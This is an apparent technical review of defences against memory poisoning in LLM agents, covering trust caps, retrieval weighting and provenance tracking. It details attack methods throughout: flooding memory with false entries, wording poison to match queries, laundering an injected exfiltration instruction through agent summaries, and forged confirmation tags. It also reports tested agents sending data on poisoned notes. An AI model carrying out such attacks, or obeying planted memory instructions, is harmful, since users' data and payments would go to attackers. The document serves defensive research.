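Here "provenance" is a number fixed by the origin label, and "content" is the estimate from the wording. If web pages have a ceiling of 0.2, a confident statement from a web page gets min(0.2, 0.96) = 0.2. A hedged remark from an employee whose channel has a ceiling of 0.9 gets min(0.9, 0.25) = 0.25. Careful wording can't raise an entry's score above the ceiling for its origin, but doubtful wording can still lower it.

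Singh tested the rule by simulating a flood of false observations. After four trusted observations established the true value, the attacker sent up to 50 observations of one false value through a channel with a ceiling of 0.2. The table gives the share of 400 trials in which the system ended up preferring the false value.

| Memory | 1 false entry | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the newest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
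| Keeps everything and takes the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Updates with r from the wording alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Updates with the capped r | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the false entries the same trust as the true ones, the attack succeeded every time. The protection therefore comes from the trust label, since the Bayesian arithmetic did not stop the attack without it.

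According to Singh, the cap holds against any number of false entries if the channel's trust is at most 0.5, and fails above about 0.55.

### How many false entries it takes

The limits follow from the update rule. Compare the asserted value with any one of its rivals. The observation multiplies the first by r and the second by (1 − r)/(n − 1), so it multiplies the odds between them by

r(n − 1)/(1 − r)

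This factor is greater than 1 only if r exceeds 1/n. With two possible values, the threshold is 0.5, which matches Singh's limit. With three values, the threshold drops to 1/3, so a channel with r = 0.4 is no longer safe.

The next table shows how many false entries it takes to overturn four trusted ones. The figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that each trusted entry has r = 0.9, that all values were equally probable at first, and that all observations are independent. With two possible values, the four trusted entries give the true value odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. Each false entry with r = 0.6 divides those odds by 1.5. Since 1.5²¹ is about 4,988 and 1.5²² is about 7,482, the false value becomes more probable at the 22nd false entry.

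| r of the false entries | Needed with two values | Needed with three values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 0.4 | No number is enough | 41 |
| 0.5 | No number is enough | 17 |
| 0.55 | 44 | 13 |
| 0.6 | 22 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 |

The gap between Singh's two limits may arise because the floods stopped at 50 entries, and 44 are needed at r = 0.55. On these assumptions, a channel at 0.51 is also unsafe, but the flood would need 220 entries.

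The trusted entries may have had an r below 0.9 in the simulation. In the third row of Singh's results, a single false entry outweighed all four trusted entries. If that false entry had the measured reliability of 0.96, it multiplied the odds by 24, so each trusted entry must have had an r below about 0.69. Trusted entries that weak would be outweighed by 8 false entries at r = 0.6, or 16 at r = 0.55. The threshold of 1/n would stay the same.

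An attacker can also raise the number of values, because Nous adds any new value to the list. Suppose the attacker can only use a channel at 0.2 and the list has two values. Four notes, each with a different new account number, raise the total to six and lower the threshold to 1/6. Each further note with the number the attacker wants now multiplies that number's odds by 0.2 × 5/0.8 = 1.25, and 40 such notes overturn the four trusted entries. The attack takes 44 false entries in total, fewer than the 50 that failed in the simulation, where the attacker asserted only one false value.

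A reliability below the threshold also makes each entry count against the value it states. With two values and r = 0.2, every false entry makes the false value four times less probable relative to the true one, so a flood of false entries strengthens the true belief. An attacker could exploit this by repeating the true account number on untrusted web pages. If Nous applies the formula as printed, seven such notes would outweigh four trusted ones and make the other number more probable. Singh did not test this. A simple fix would be to ignore observations with an r below 1/n.

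### Copies counted as witnesses

The update multiplies in a separate factor for every entry. This is correct only if the observations are independent, meaning that once the true value is fixed, an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. Twenty-two notes taken from one altered web page are not independent, since they are all wrong for the same reason, but the update would still treat them as 22 independent observations.

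A standard formula gives an idea of the overcount. If reports have normally distributed errors and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then k reports are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 22 notes are worth 1.9 reports, and no number of them is worth more than 2. With exact copies, ρ is 1 and the whole set is worth one report. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the equivalent for yes-or-no facts. If each report is right 65% of the time and reports from one source have a correlation of 0.3, the second agreeing report adds 53% as much evidence as the first, and the third adds 18%.

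A memory system could therefore count each source once. In the two-value case, an attacker with r = 0.6 would then need 22 pages that the system regards as separate sources, which is more work than repeating one page 22 times. But counting each source once discards evidence if its reports are independent. Shao and colleagues measured both effects by giving language models six reports from two sources, along with the exact error rates and correlations, and asking for a probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without further help. When the reports were independent, an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source raised both models' mean squared error by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.21 in the probability.

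Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to overcount, treating three perfect copies as 2.9 independent reports. The same instruction reduced its squared error by 0.030 when the reports were copies and increased it by about the same amount when they were independent. The rule is therefore suitable when the system knows that entries are copies and the model would otherwise count them separately.

In practice, the memory has no record of how strongly two entries depend on each other. Three agents that read the same altered page will write three differently worded notes under three names. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents that share a model family, document collection or tool may supply much less independent information than one would expect from the number of their messages.

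Letting a model judge all the notes together does not reliably solve this either. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models on claims about invented people. Two locally run models accepted far more lies when the number of reports rose from one to three, even when told that the copies had a single source. Gemini 2.5 Pro took this information into account and accepted none of the lies. The researchers supplied the information, so the experiment doesn't show that any model can discover a shared source unaided.

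### True corrections from untrusted channels

The cap can also reduce accuracy because it treats true and false statements from a channel alike. Singh sent true corrections through a channel capped at 0.3. Nous had given the right answer in every scenario with contradictions without the cap, but its accuracy fell to 54% on average with it. Accuracy was 88% where conflicts were sparse and 21% where there was a lot of noise.

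A small coding assistant showed the same trade-off. When a false note from the web claimed that a project had moved to MongoDB, an assistant that retrieved the raw notes always repeated the claim, and one using Nous never did. When Singh sent a legitimate correction through a low-trust channel, the assistant using raw notes answered correctly and the one using Nous answered incorrectly.

This is a serious drawback in the supplier example. When a supplier changes banks, the news will probably arrive by email or on its website, which are the channels an attacker would use. A ceiling low enough to block a forged notice also blocks a real one. The company would need to confirm the change another way, for example by having an employee phone the supplier and enter the new account number through a trusted channel.

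Even then, Nous might be slow to accept it. Under the assumptions in the table above, overturning four trusted entries takes five new ones of equal reliability, because the update treats the fact as fixed and the old entries as evidence against the change. Nous can correct for this with decay, which gradually moves the probabilities towards equality when no new observations arrive. If decay has lowered the old number's probability to 0.9, two trusted entries are enough to overturn it. But the same decay helps an attacker, who then needs 6 false entries with r = 0.6 instead of 22. None of Singh's tests show how well decay works.

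When the evidence is weak on both sides, an agent could also decline to answer. *MMA* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that scores each retrieved item by the credibility of its source, its age and its agreement with other items, and has the agent abstain if their total support is too weak. For a payment, waiting for someone to check the account is usually better than guessing.

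Singh's results also come from small synthetic tests in which the experimenter assigned every ceiling correctly. Real channels are harder to grade. Singh puts tool output in the same low class as scraped web pages, but a tool may return records from a company's own database.

### Ranking by similarity and trust

Most memory systems store notes as text and have no list of values to update. They can still use the origin label when they decide which notes to retrieve. Aegis, the memory layer that Karunanidhi evaluated, adds a trust term to the search score:

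score = w_s · similarity + w_t · τ + other terms

The label determines τ, which is 0 for untrusted content, 0.5 for unknown, 0.7 for internal, 0.85 for privileged and 1 for system content. The other terms cover the entry's past usefulness, its age and further provenance data. A writer can label an entry below the writer's own trust level but not above it.

If two entries are equal in the other terms, an untrusted one outranks an internal one only when its advantage in similarity is greater than

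w_t · Δ / w_s

where Δ is the difference in τ, here 0.7. Aegis shipped with w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.15 × 0.7/0.60 = 0.175. Because Karunanidhi's poison copied the wording of the questions, it gained 0.32 in similarity over the true evidence. This is well above the margin, so the trust term could not have stopped it.

Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, for a margin of 0.544. Suppose the true note has a similarity of 0.50 to the question and the false one 0.82. (These two values are invented, with the measured difference.)

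- At the shipped weights, the true note scores 0.300 + 0.105 = 0.405 and the false one 0.492, so the false one ranks higher.
- At the corrected weights, the true note scores 0.225 + 0.245 = 0.470 and the false one 0.369, so the true one ranks higher.

On the same 120 questions as in the screening test, again with 15 entries retrieved for each, the results agreed with the arithmetic.

| Memory | Margin | Accuracy | Poison in retrieved context | Poison ranked first |
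|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none needed | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned, no trust term | 0 | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned, shipped weights | 0.175 | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Poisoned, corrected weights | 0.544 | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

The difference between 0.300 and 0.317 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). The shipped weights moved the poison out of first place for 13% of the questions, but all three false notes still reached the model. The corrected weights produced a real improvement, though the memory retained only 56% of its utility.

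### When the true evidence is untrusted

In that experiment, only the poison had an untrusted label, so the label alone identified it. Karunanidhi built two more versions of the memory to test what happens when legitimate content is labeled untrusted too.

In the first, Corpus M, 18.7% of the entries were harmless but labelled untrusted, alongside the same poison, so about 94% of the untrusted content was harmless. The corrected weights still raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. But Karunanidhi had relabelled only entries that contained no answers, so demoting untrusted entries removed distractions as well as poison without losing any answers. The 0.700 was therefore achieved under favourable conditions.

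Corpus N contained no poison, but every entry containing an answer was untrusted. Without the trust term, accuracy was 0.8583, about the same as for clean memory. With the corrected weights, accuracy was 0.0417, and the search returned no true evidence for any of the 120 questions. In 96.2% of cases the model said it could not answer, which is at least safer than giving a false answer.

The loss was total because an untrusted entry has to beat an internal one by 0.544 in similarity to outrank it. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so an untrusted entry can never outrank an internal entry with a similarity above 0.456. In a store of about 250 entries from one person's conversations, many internal entries apparently score above that for any question, even if they don't answer it. If a fact reaches the memory only through an untrusted channel, the search will never return it. An attacker could use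 this to hide information, and an integration that mislabels a good source as untrusted would have the same effect.

Real stores will fall between these two versions. Karunanidhi estimates that if 10% of the evidence is untrusted, about 10% of the answerable questions are lost. The extrapolation seems reasonable, but no one has measured the share in a working system.

The corrected weights also excluded poison less completely than honest content from untrusted sources. In the first experiment, 8.8% of the retrieved context was still poison at these weights. An untrusted entry only has to outscore the 15th-best trusted one to be retrieved, and a note that copies the question can sometimes do this. Honest untrusted evidence, which nobody has tailored to the question, did worse.

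Karunanidhi concludes that no weight can work in a sum of this kind, because a margin large enough to exceed the attacker's gain in similarity also exceeds the lead that true evidence has over unrelated notes. The argument is plausible, but the experiment covered only two margins, 0.175 and 0.544, with one embedding model. A margin of 0.35 would have been just enough to offset the poison's average gain, and might have left some of the untrusted evidence in the results. Testing it would be cheap, since the four runs on the mixed versions cost $11.22 in total.

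### Multiplying instead of adding

A system can also rank entries by similarity multiplied by trust, as *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does for teams of agents with a shared memory. The system first removes entries that the requesting agent has no permission to read, then ranks the rest using a trust value between 0 and 1. If an entry's origin is untrusted or poisoned, the system multiplies its trust value by 0.25, in addition to any low rating of the source itself.

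Multiplication doesn't remove the conflict that Karunanidhi found. With a factor of 0.25, an untrusted entry has to be more than four times as similar as a trusted one to outrank it. Even a perfect match scores only 0.25, so untrusted evidence again drops out of the results if enough trusted notes have a similarity above 0.25. A milder factor may not offset the attacker's gain in similarity. In the example with similarities of 0.50 and 0.82, the true note ranks first only if the factor is below 0.61. Honest untrusted evidence with a similarity of 0.80 would then score less than 0.49 and rank behind unrelated trusted notes at 0.50.

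MAP-Graph's tests did not show this problem, perhaps because it starts each task with an empty memory, so few entries compete. On 2,700 synthetic tasks, it allowed unsafe actions in 1.52% of cases with the trust value on and 8.56% with it off. It also completed slightly more of the harmless tasks with the trust value on (90.2%) than with it off (88.8%).

However, the trust value made no difference on tasks that involved poisoned entries, where no attack succeeded in either version. When the researchers instead switched off a final check, which considers the origin of the supporting entries and the risk of the proposed action, 34.9% of these attacks succeeded. The results come from a single run with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but they suggest that in this system the label was more useful for deciding whether to allow risky actions than for ranking entries.

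### A limit on untrusted results

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the trust term with a quota on untrusted entries in the retrieved context. If the quota is 2 entries out of 15, an attacker cannot get a third one retrieved by increasing its similarity to the query. Honest evidence from untrusted sources could still appear, because the system would not lower its score. Karunanidhi did not build or test the quota.

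The effect would depend on the size of the limit. Karunanidhi's poison took up exactly 20% of the results, so a limit of 20% would have admitted all of it. A limit of one entry would reduce poison to at most 6.7% of the context, less than the 8.8% at the corrected weights. That one poisoned entry might still mislead the model, since it would be the closest match to the question.

A quota also does not protect honest evidence that competes with poison for the same places. Karunanidhi expects that a quota could not reduce genuine evidence to zero, but this holds only if the attacker leaves some of the untrusted places free. If the true answer comes from an untrusted source and the quota allows two untrusted entries, two false notes worded like the question will take both places. Corpus N contained no poison and Corpus M contained no honest untrusted evidence, so neither would reveal this failure.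 Testing for it would require a store that contains both.

The quota could work better if the model also received each entry's label and could discount the untrusted ones. The software would have to attach the labels in a form that stored text cannot imitate. Otherwise, an attacker could begin a false note with "confirmed by the finance department". *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that a claim about where a message came from changes how much weight models give the message, even when nothing confirms the claim.

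## Keeping the origin label through summaries and tools

Ranking and weighting by origin work only if the labels are right, as Singh's simulation showed. An attacker can get a trusted label on a false statement without tampering with the labels, because agents constantly rewrite what they read and pass it on.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a web page while researching a task. The page includes an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent paraphrases the page and saves the result as a note. Weeks later, a user asks about backups, a memory search returns the note, and the agent sends the customer list to the attacker. If the memory software labels entries by who wrote them, it labels the note as the agent's own, and nothing in the store links the note to the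 web page.

When an agent writes a note from a web page, it can launder an attacker's text, which then passes for the agent's own. Several defences try to keep the web page's label attached to the note and use it to decide what the agent may do with the note. This limits the harm that any untrusted entry can do, whether or not it is poisoned, but it doesn't detect poisoning.

### Three ways to lose the label

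Louck describes three forms of laundering. The first is the agent's own summary, as in the backup example. The second is an echo from a trusted tool. If the agent passes the web page to the company's translation tool and saves the output, the memory software may label it "trusted tool", even though the attacker wrote the content. The third is manufactured corroboration. The attacker puts the same address on three web pages, the agent stores three notes that agree, and a system that counts agreeing notes treats the address as confirmed.

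Summaries very often lose the origin label. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models condensed an agent's observations into memories, with a prompt that did not ask them to keep track of sources. In one case, a web page's suggestion to resume a certain workflow became a "user workflow memory". In scenarios based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that do office and banking tasks, 96 to 100% of the malicious observations became memories that looked like the user's own history or wishes, but only 5 to 49% of them led to an unauthorised action in the next task. A test that counts only successful attacks would therefore miss most of these memories.

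Labels can also get lost when no one is attacking the system. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory pipeline whose merging step rebuilt each note's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any provenance field not on the list. The developers now test that these fields survive each step. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, calls provenance "usually the first casualty of consolidation" because a summary combines many sourced episodes into one text without a source.

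### Biba's rule

Computer security has an old rule against this. In 1977 K. J. Biba of the MITRE Corporation proposed integrity levels for data, and as Louck summarises the principle, low-integrity inputs may not raise an item's trust. Anything derived from several inputs gets the lowest level among them:

trust(output) = min(trust of all inputs)

Taint-tracking software labels untrusted content when it arrives and copies the label to everything derived from it. A note that combines a user's request with an untrusted web page is therefore also labeled untrusted.

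In an ordinary program, taint tracking can follow each value from one variable to the next, but a language model produces no record of which passages in its prompt influenced which words in its output. The memory software can treat everything the model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted, which will restrict many harmless notes, or it can estimate how much each passage influenced a note, though the estimate will sometimes be wrong.

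### A graph of what came from what

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, allow for both. Their system records where each entry came from as a graph:

1. When an agent writes an entry, the software signs it with that agent's cryptographic key and adds it to a log in which later changes would show.
2. It records the entries that were in the prompt at that moment as the new entry's parents. Each parent gets a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on the text.
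3. It calculates the new entry's trust level from the parents' levels and weights.
4. When a search returns the entry, the software checks the signature and puts the trust level next to the text in the prompt.
5. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment or an email, it checks whether the entries behind the action's parameters have an untrusted ancestor.

Level 0 means trusted, 1 derived from trusted entries, 2 derived from untrusted ones, and 3 external. A higher number is less safe, so the rule takes the maximum over all parents p whose weight w exceeds a threshold τ:

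level(new entry) = max of level(p), over all p with w(p) > τ

Suppose the web page in the backup example has level 3 and a weight of 0.9, and τ is 0.3. The note also gets level 3, and the system blocks the transfer weeks later. The agent can still use the note to answer harmless questions.

There are three ways to set the weights. The simplest gives every entry in the prompt a weight of 1. Another uses a second LLM to judge each parent's influence, and the third measures the model's attention, which requires access to its internals.

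If no parent exceeds the threshold, the new entry counts as trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this rule conservative because it assigns no untrusted ancestor without evidence, but acknowledge that it is also the most permissive choice for the check on actions. If an attacker gets the judge to score the web page low, the note counts as trusted despite its origin.

Repeated summaries can have the same effect. Suppose the judge gives the first summary a weight of 0.9 and each later one 0.7 times the weight before it, so that five summaries have weights of 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ = 0.3, the untrusted label stays through four summaries and is lost at the fifth. A threshold of 0.2 would keep it through all five. Ouyang and Hou scripted this sequence, so it doesn't show how quickly a real judge's scores fall.

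The main test of MemLineage compares it with no defence and with signatures alone, on three attacks. Signatures alone stopped only the attack whose entries came from an unregistered writer, because an authorised writer had signed the poisoned entries in the other two. MemLineage stopped all three. Each result comes from a scripted run without a language model, so it confirms that the logic works as designed but doesn't measure a success rate.

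A smaller test with live models resembled the backup example. The agent summarised an external document in one session and acted on the summary in another. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the unsafe action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. Neither model took it with MemLineage, but there were so few trials that the true rates could still be as high as 16% and 28%.

Ouyang and Hou also tested three ways to bypass their system, and all three worked at the default settings. One omitted the untrusted parent from the record, one gave it a weight of only 0.2, and one used a chain of five summaries. A strict mode blocked all three. It refuses any sensitive action based on an entry with no recorded parents. This also blocks such actions when they are based on reminders the user typed in directly, so the user would have to confirm those reminders again.

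Checking individual parameters makes taint tracking less restrictive. The researchers set up 13 legitimate actions whose prompts mixed trusted and untrusted text, such as a genuine bill next to an external note. A rule that blocked sensitive actions whenever untrusted text was present allowed none of them. A rule that checked each parameter separately allowed 9, either because the value came from the bill or because the system replaced the attacker's value with the bill's. It also kept out all 13 of the attacker's values. Replacing a value requires a trusted source for the correct one. In a related test on AgentDojo banking tasks, that source was the benchmark's answers.

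### A firewall between memory and tools

Xu and colleagues apply Biba's rule to each claim in a note instead of to the note as a whole. Their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) gives a claim no more authority than its least trusted source has, which they call non-amplification. The authority levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The software assigns these levels from its own records of how the content arrived, so a sentence such as "the user has confirmed this" has no effect.

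Each action requires a minimum level:

| Action | Minimum level |
|---|---|
| Searching or reading | External |
| Opening a saved workflow or account page | User history |
| Sending, posting or deleting | User-confirmed |
| Buying or booking | User-confirmed |
| Changing a password or other secret | User-confirmed |

In the backup example, the agent proposes to send the customer list to an address. PPMF looks for the memory that supplied the address, using an explicit reference if there is one and otherwise comparing the address with those in the memories' metadata. It finds the note, which has the level "external", and blocks the transfer. If several memories contain the address, PPMF uses the lowest level among them. If the match is unclear, it treats all the retrieved memories as possible sources, so a confirmed note on another subject can't make the external note count as confirmed.

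The firewall also handles external content that a trusted tool repeats. The "trusted tool" level means only that the connection to the tool is authentic. If the tool processed a web page, its output still counts as external.

On 3,680 web pages adapted from another benchmark, BrowseSafe-Bench, a filter for injection phrases let through 60.9% of the unauthorised actions. PPMF blocked all of them and allowed every legitimate action. It also let through no unauthorised actions in 629 attacks based on logs of real agent runs, which puts the true success rate of such attacks below about 0.5%.

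These zeros follow largely from the design of the test. Every legitimate high-risk action came with a recorded user confirmation and no malicious one did, and the firewall checks for that confirmation. Xu and colleagues limit the result to cases where the labels, confirmations and risk classes are correct. The results for the alternatives are more informative. When a model had to infer the source from a memory's wording, a strict version blocked every legitimate action and a permissive one allowed 98.4% of the attacks. Asking the model to mention sources in its notes didn't help either. With Qwen2.5-3B and no firewall, attack success rose from 87% to 97% in one set of scenarios and from 8% to 22% in another. The label therefore has to be in metadata that the model can't write, and the software has to check it before the action.

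The researchers also corrupted some of the metadata to see how much the firewall depends on it:

| Change to the metadata | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 20% of source labels missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 10% of sources relabelled as user history | 0% | 100% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risky actions labelled read-only | 11.2% | 100% |

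Missing labels only make the system less convenient. Forged confirmations let attacks through at about the forgery rate. Wrong source labels did no harm here because user history alone is not enough to authorise a high-risk action. Poor search results can also block legitimate actions. With 20 distracting memories in the store and 10 results per search, PPMF allowed only 79.4% of confirmed actions, because the search often failed to return the memory containing the confirmation.

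### Binding authority to origin

Louck's own system is called TMA-NM, for "Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable". It has four parts.

The first binds each memory entry's authority to its origin when the agent writes the entry. Untrusted content gets no authority to cause actions. An agent's own notes may be used as information, and content from users and trusted tools may lead to actions. A monitor outside the model assigns the origin based on the channel the content came through, and neither the model nor the attacker can change that assignment.

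The second part is propagation, which makes any entry derived from untrusted content untrusted too, however harmless its wording. The note about backups therefore stays untrusted after the agent rewrites it. The monitor treats a tool's output as untrusted if any of the inputs were untrusted or if the tool isn't on a list of authoritative sources, without trying to follow data inside the program. Under this rule, the translated web page is also untrusted.

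The third part allows untrusted information to lead to an action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user authorises the action. The authorisation covers one tool, one value and one amount, and works only once, so an attacker can't wait for the user to approve a transfer and then change the recipient.

Counting sources raises the Sybil problem, which J. R. Douceur described in 2002. A system that counts identities will count a person once for each identity they create. Three web pages with the same address may all belong to the attacker. TMA-NM ignores them because it counts only trusted sources. It counts two trusted sources separately only if they have different cryptographic identities, different administrators and no shared data supplier. A company's own registry and its bank would qualify, but two services from the same vendor would not.

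*PerMIT* (2026), another design for protecting memory, also does not count repetition as endorsement. It requires more endorsers than the number of identities an attacker could control, and notes that honest endorsers can still approve poisoned entries by mistake.

The fourth part of TMA-NM is a log of all writes and decisions. Each record includes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the one before it, so altering an old record breaks the chain of hashes. Investigators can use the log to find a channel that has been producing wrong labels, but the log doesn't stop attacks.

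When the agent proposes a consequential action, the monitor decides as follows:

1. Take the value that matters for security, such as the recipient's address.
2. Look for untrusted entries among the retrieved memories that suggest this value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Count the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. If there are at least two, allow the action.
4. Check for an unused user authorisation for exactly this action. If there is one, mark it as used and allow the action.
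5. Otherwise, refuse.

In the backup example, the monitor finds the note at step 2. No trusted source confirms the address and no user has authorised the transfer, so the monitor blocks the transfer. If the address had belonged to the company's real backup provider and appeared in both the supplier registry and the provider's authenticated records, step 3 would have allowed the transfer. The decision takes about 1.3 microseconds, compared with about 2 seconds for an LLM judge.

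The system depends on the propagation in step 2. If the monitor failed to record that the note came from the web page, it would find no untrusted entry and allow the transfer. Ouyang and Hou found the same gap in MemLineage when they left out a parent. The monitor still has to know what the agent had read when it wrote the note, although Louck presents binding to origin as an alternative to following derivations. In practice, TMA-NM differs in that it assumes these records are complete and has no weights that an attacker could push below a threshold.

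### Three theorems and their scope

Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering can raise the authority it gives an entry. If D(x) is the authority of entry x, and t is some sequence of summaries, tool echoes and planted agreement, a malleable defence has at least one case where

D(t(x)) > D(x)

The paper states three theorems about a simplified model of an agent that writes, retrieves and acts:

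- Any defence that decides from an entry's content, or from a derivation link that can be inferred from the content, is malleable and lets an untrusted entry cause a consequential action.
- Without binding to origin at write time, such an action is also possible, so the binding is necessary within the model.
- Binding to origin, together with the requirement for two independent trusted sources or a user authorisation, is sufficient to prevent it.

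The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two sources. A program called TLC checked every state the model can reach. For the first theorem, TLC needed to find only one failure, and it found a short one in which an agent writes an untrusted entry, paraphrases it and acts on it. The third theorem requires that no reachable state fail, and TLC found no failures in 3,270 reachable states.

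Louck extends the third theorem to larger memories with an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no single step can break, so it always holds. TLC confirmed both properties for the small model, including for states the system could never reach. Louck argues by hand that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference, going through each type of step and showing, for example, that a paraphrase changes only an entry's text and derivation links, which the monitor doesn't use. Louck claims a machine-checked invariant and leaves a full machine-checked proof for memories of any size to future work.

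The theorems assume that a paraphrase can erase a derivation link but can never change an origin label. The third theorem would fail if a paraphrase could also change the label, and the counterexample to derivation links depends on a paraphrase being able to erase them. The proof is useful because it shows that nothing else in the design can go wrong, but it can't show that a real memory system will keep its labels as reliably as the model does.

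### Eight models, five defences

Louck then tested the predictions on eight models from six vendors, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scenarios come from 12 fields, such as finance and healthcare, and involve paying, wiring money, purchasing, changing settings or sending data. In the table below, "capability control" stands for systems such as CaMeL and Fides, which track the trust level of data within a session. The baseline treats everything retrieved from memory as clean.

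| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed, with confirmation from trusted sources | Legitimate actions allowed, without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Capability control | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

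The 0% in the last column means the user has to confirm such actions once, which seems reasonable for a payment to an account known only from a web page. Each form of laundering had 192 trials per defence, so TMA-NM's true failure rate in these scenarios is probably below 2%.

Every defence in this test is a fixed rule, so the models only determine how often an agent attempts the harmful action. Without a defence, agents attempted it in 74% of cases after a summary, 68% after a tool echo and 61% after planted agreement. The lineage rule stops only the third attack, which leaves an average of 47% across the three. The benchmark therefore measures how readily agents act on poisoned memories. It provides little independent evidence about the defences, because their results follow from the rules Louck gave them.

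### Are the baselines fair?

Louck built the benchmark and wrote the rules for the competing defences, without running the original software. Louck publishes the rules and says that each is the strongest faithful version of its type, but this is doubtful in several cases.

The lineage rule is based on the assumption that a summary erases the link to the web page. In MemLineage's main test, the software automatically recorded every retrieved entry as a parent, and the link survived. Louck partly addresses this with a stricter rule that blocks an action whenever the link is unclear. On three models, the stricter rule reduced the success rate of attacks after a summary from 78% to 0%. However, 74% of attacks still succeeded after a tool echo, and the rule blocked every legitimate action of unclear origin.

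The result for echoes assumes that a tool's output has a trusted link regardless of what the tool processed. A lineage system could instead give the output the label of its inputs, as PPMF does. Louck replies that a lineage system with reliable origin labels would be an instance of TMA-NM, not a competitor to it. This reply is consistent, but it means that lineage fails partly by definition.

*PerMIT* raises a similar objection in support of capability control. The failures occur in a configuration that treats retrieved memory as trusted, so they don't show that every deployment of CaMeL or Fides would fail.

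The content-scoring rule approves a value if one supporting entry looks harmless or if two entries agree. The paper offers SuperLocalMemory as an example of this type, although that system scores agents by their record. Real judges did better than the rule. On three models, Louck had an LLM rate each entry from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and varied the score at which the system blocked it:

| Block at a score of | Legitimate actions allowed | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
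|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
| 50 | 88.9% | 22.2% |
| 75 | 100% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 55.6% |

No threshold stopped all the attacks and allowed all the legitimate actions, which is consistent with the first theorem. But a threshold of 75 allowed all 27 legitimate actions and less than half as many attacks as a threshold of 100. The 68% for content scoring therefore overstates the weakness of a judge, at least on these models, though the 25.9% is still far too high for a company to rely on a judge alone.

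A larger comparison included undisguised attacks, disguised attacks, and attacks with forged confirmations such as "[Finance-verified]". The judge reduced attack success from 31.2% to 10.6% overall and lowered task completion by about 3 percentage points. It flagged nothing on GPT-5. TMA-NM allowed none of 4,032 attacks and completed as many tasks as an agent without a defence. The forged confirmations had no effect on it because they were part of an untrusted entry.

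### Removing parts, waiting and changing the memory

The same larger comparison also tested TMA-NM with each part removed. Without binding to origin, attack success returned to the undefended level of 22 to 44%, depending on the type of attack. Without confirmation by trusted sources, attacks still failed, but task completion fell from 96% to 77% because some tasks needed outside information. Removing the log changed neither figure.

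Leaving an entry dormant gave the attacker no advantage. With up to eight sessions between planting and use, agents without a defence took the harmful action in 51 to 61% of cases, and TMA-NM allowed none. This is expected because the monitor's rule does not use time. TMA-NM differs in this respect from trust scores, which a patient attacker can build up.

A test with Mem0 is better evidence that the labels can survive, since Mem0 rewrites and merges what it stores. Across six models, half of the 96 attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with TMA-NM. Both setups allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions. The labels survived because the monitor kept them in its own record, outside the text that Mem0 rewrote. In a separate test, agents made a series of tool calls instead of a single proposal, and TMA-NM reduced attack success from 61.7% to zero over 128 runs.

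Louck also recreated four published attacks, which succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence and never with TMA-NM. The closest to the backup example is Trojan Hippo, which uses one tool result to plant a dormant instruction to send out data. It succeeded in 78% of cases both without a defence and with the lineage rule. Louck says the rule didn't help because the attacker's address didn't conflict with any value in the registry. MemLineage checks whether an address has an untrusted ancestor, which doesn't require such a conflict, so this result is weak evidence of how MemLineage would perform.

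### What a correct label leaves open

All of TMA-NM's guarantees depend on the monitor authenticating each channel and labeling it correctly. Louck suggests using signed tool responses and authenticated connections. These prove which tool sent a message, but not who wrote its contents. An authenticated email server can still deliver an attacker's email. Someone has to decide for each tool whether it is an authoritative source, and a wrong decision allows laundering that the monitor won't detect.

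Louck argues that requiring two sources limits the damage from any one compromised channel, and reports tests on three models. A single compromised source could not get an untrusted value approved. Two independent compromised sources succeeded in 67% of cases, but requiring three sources stopped them. Two compromised sources with the same administrator also succeeded in 67% of cases when the monitor only counted sources, but never when it checked for shared administrators.

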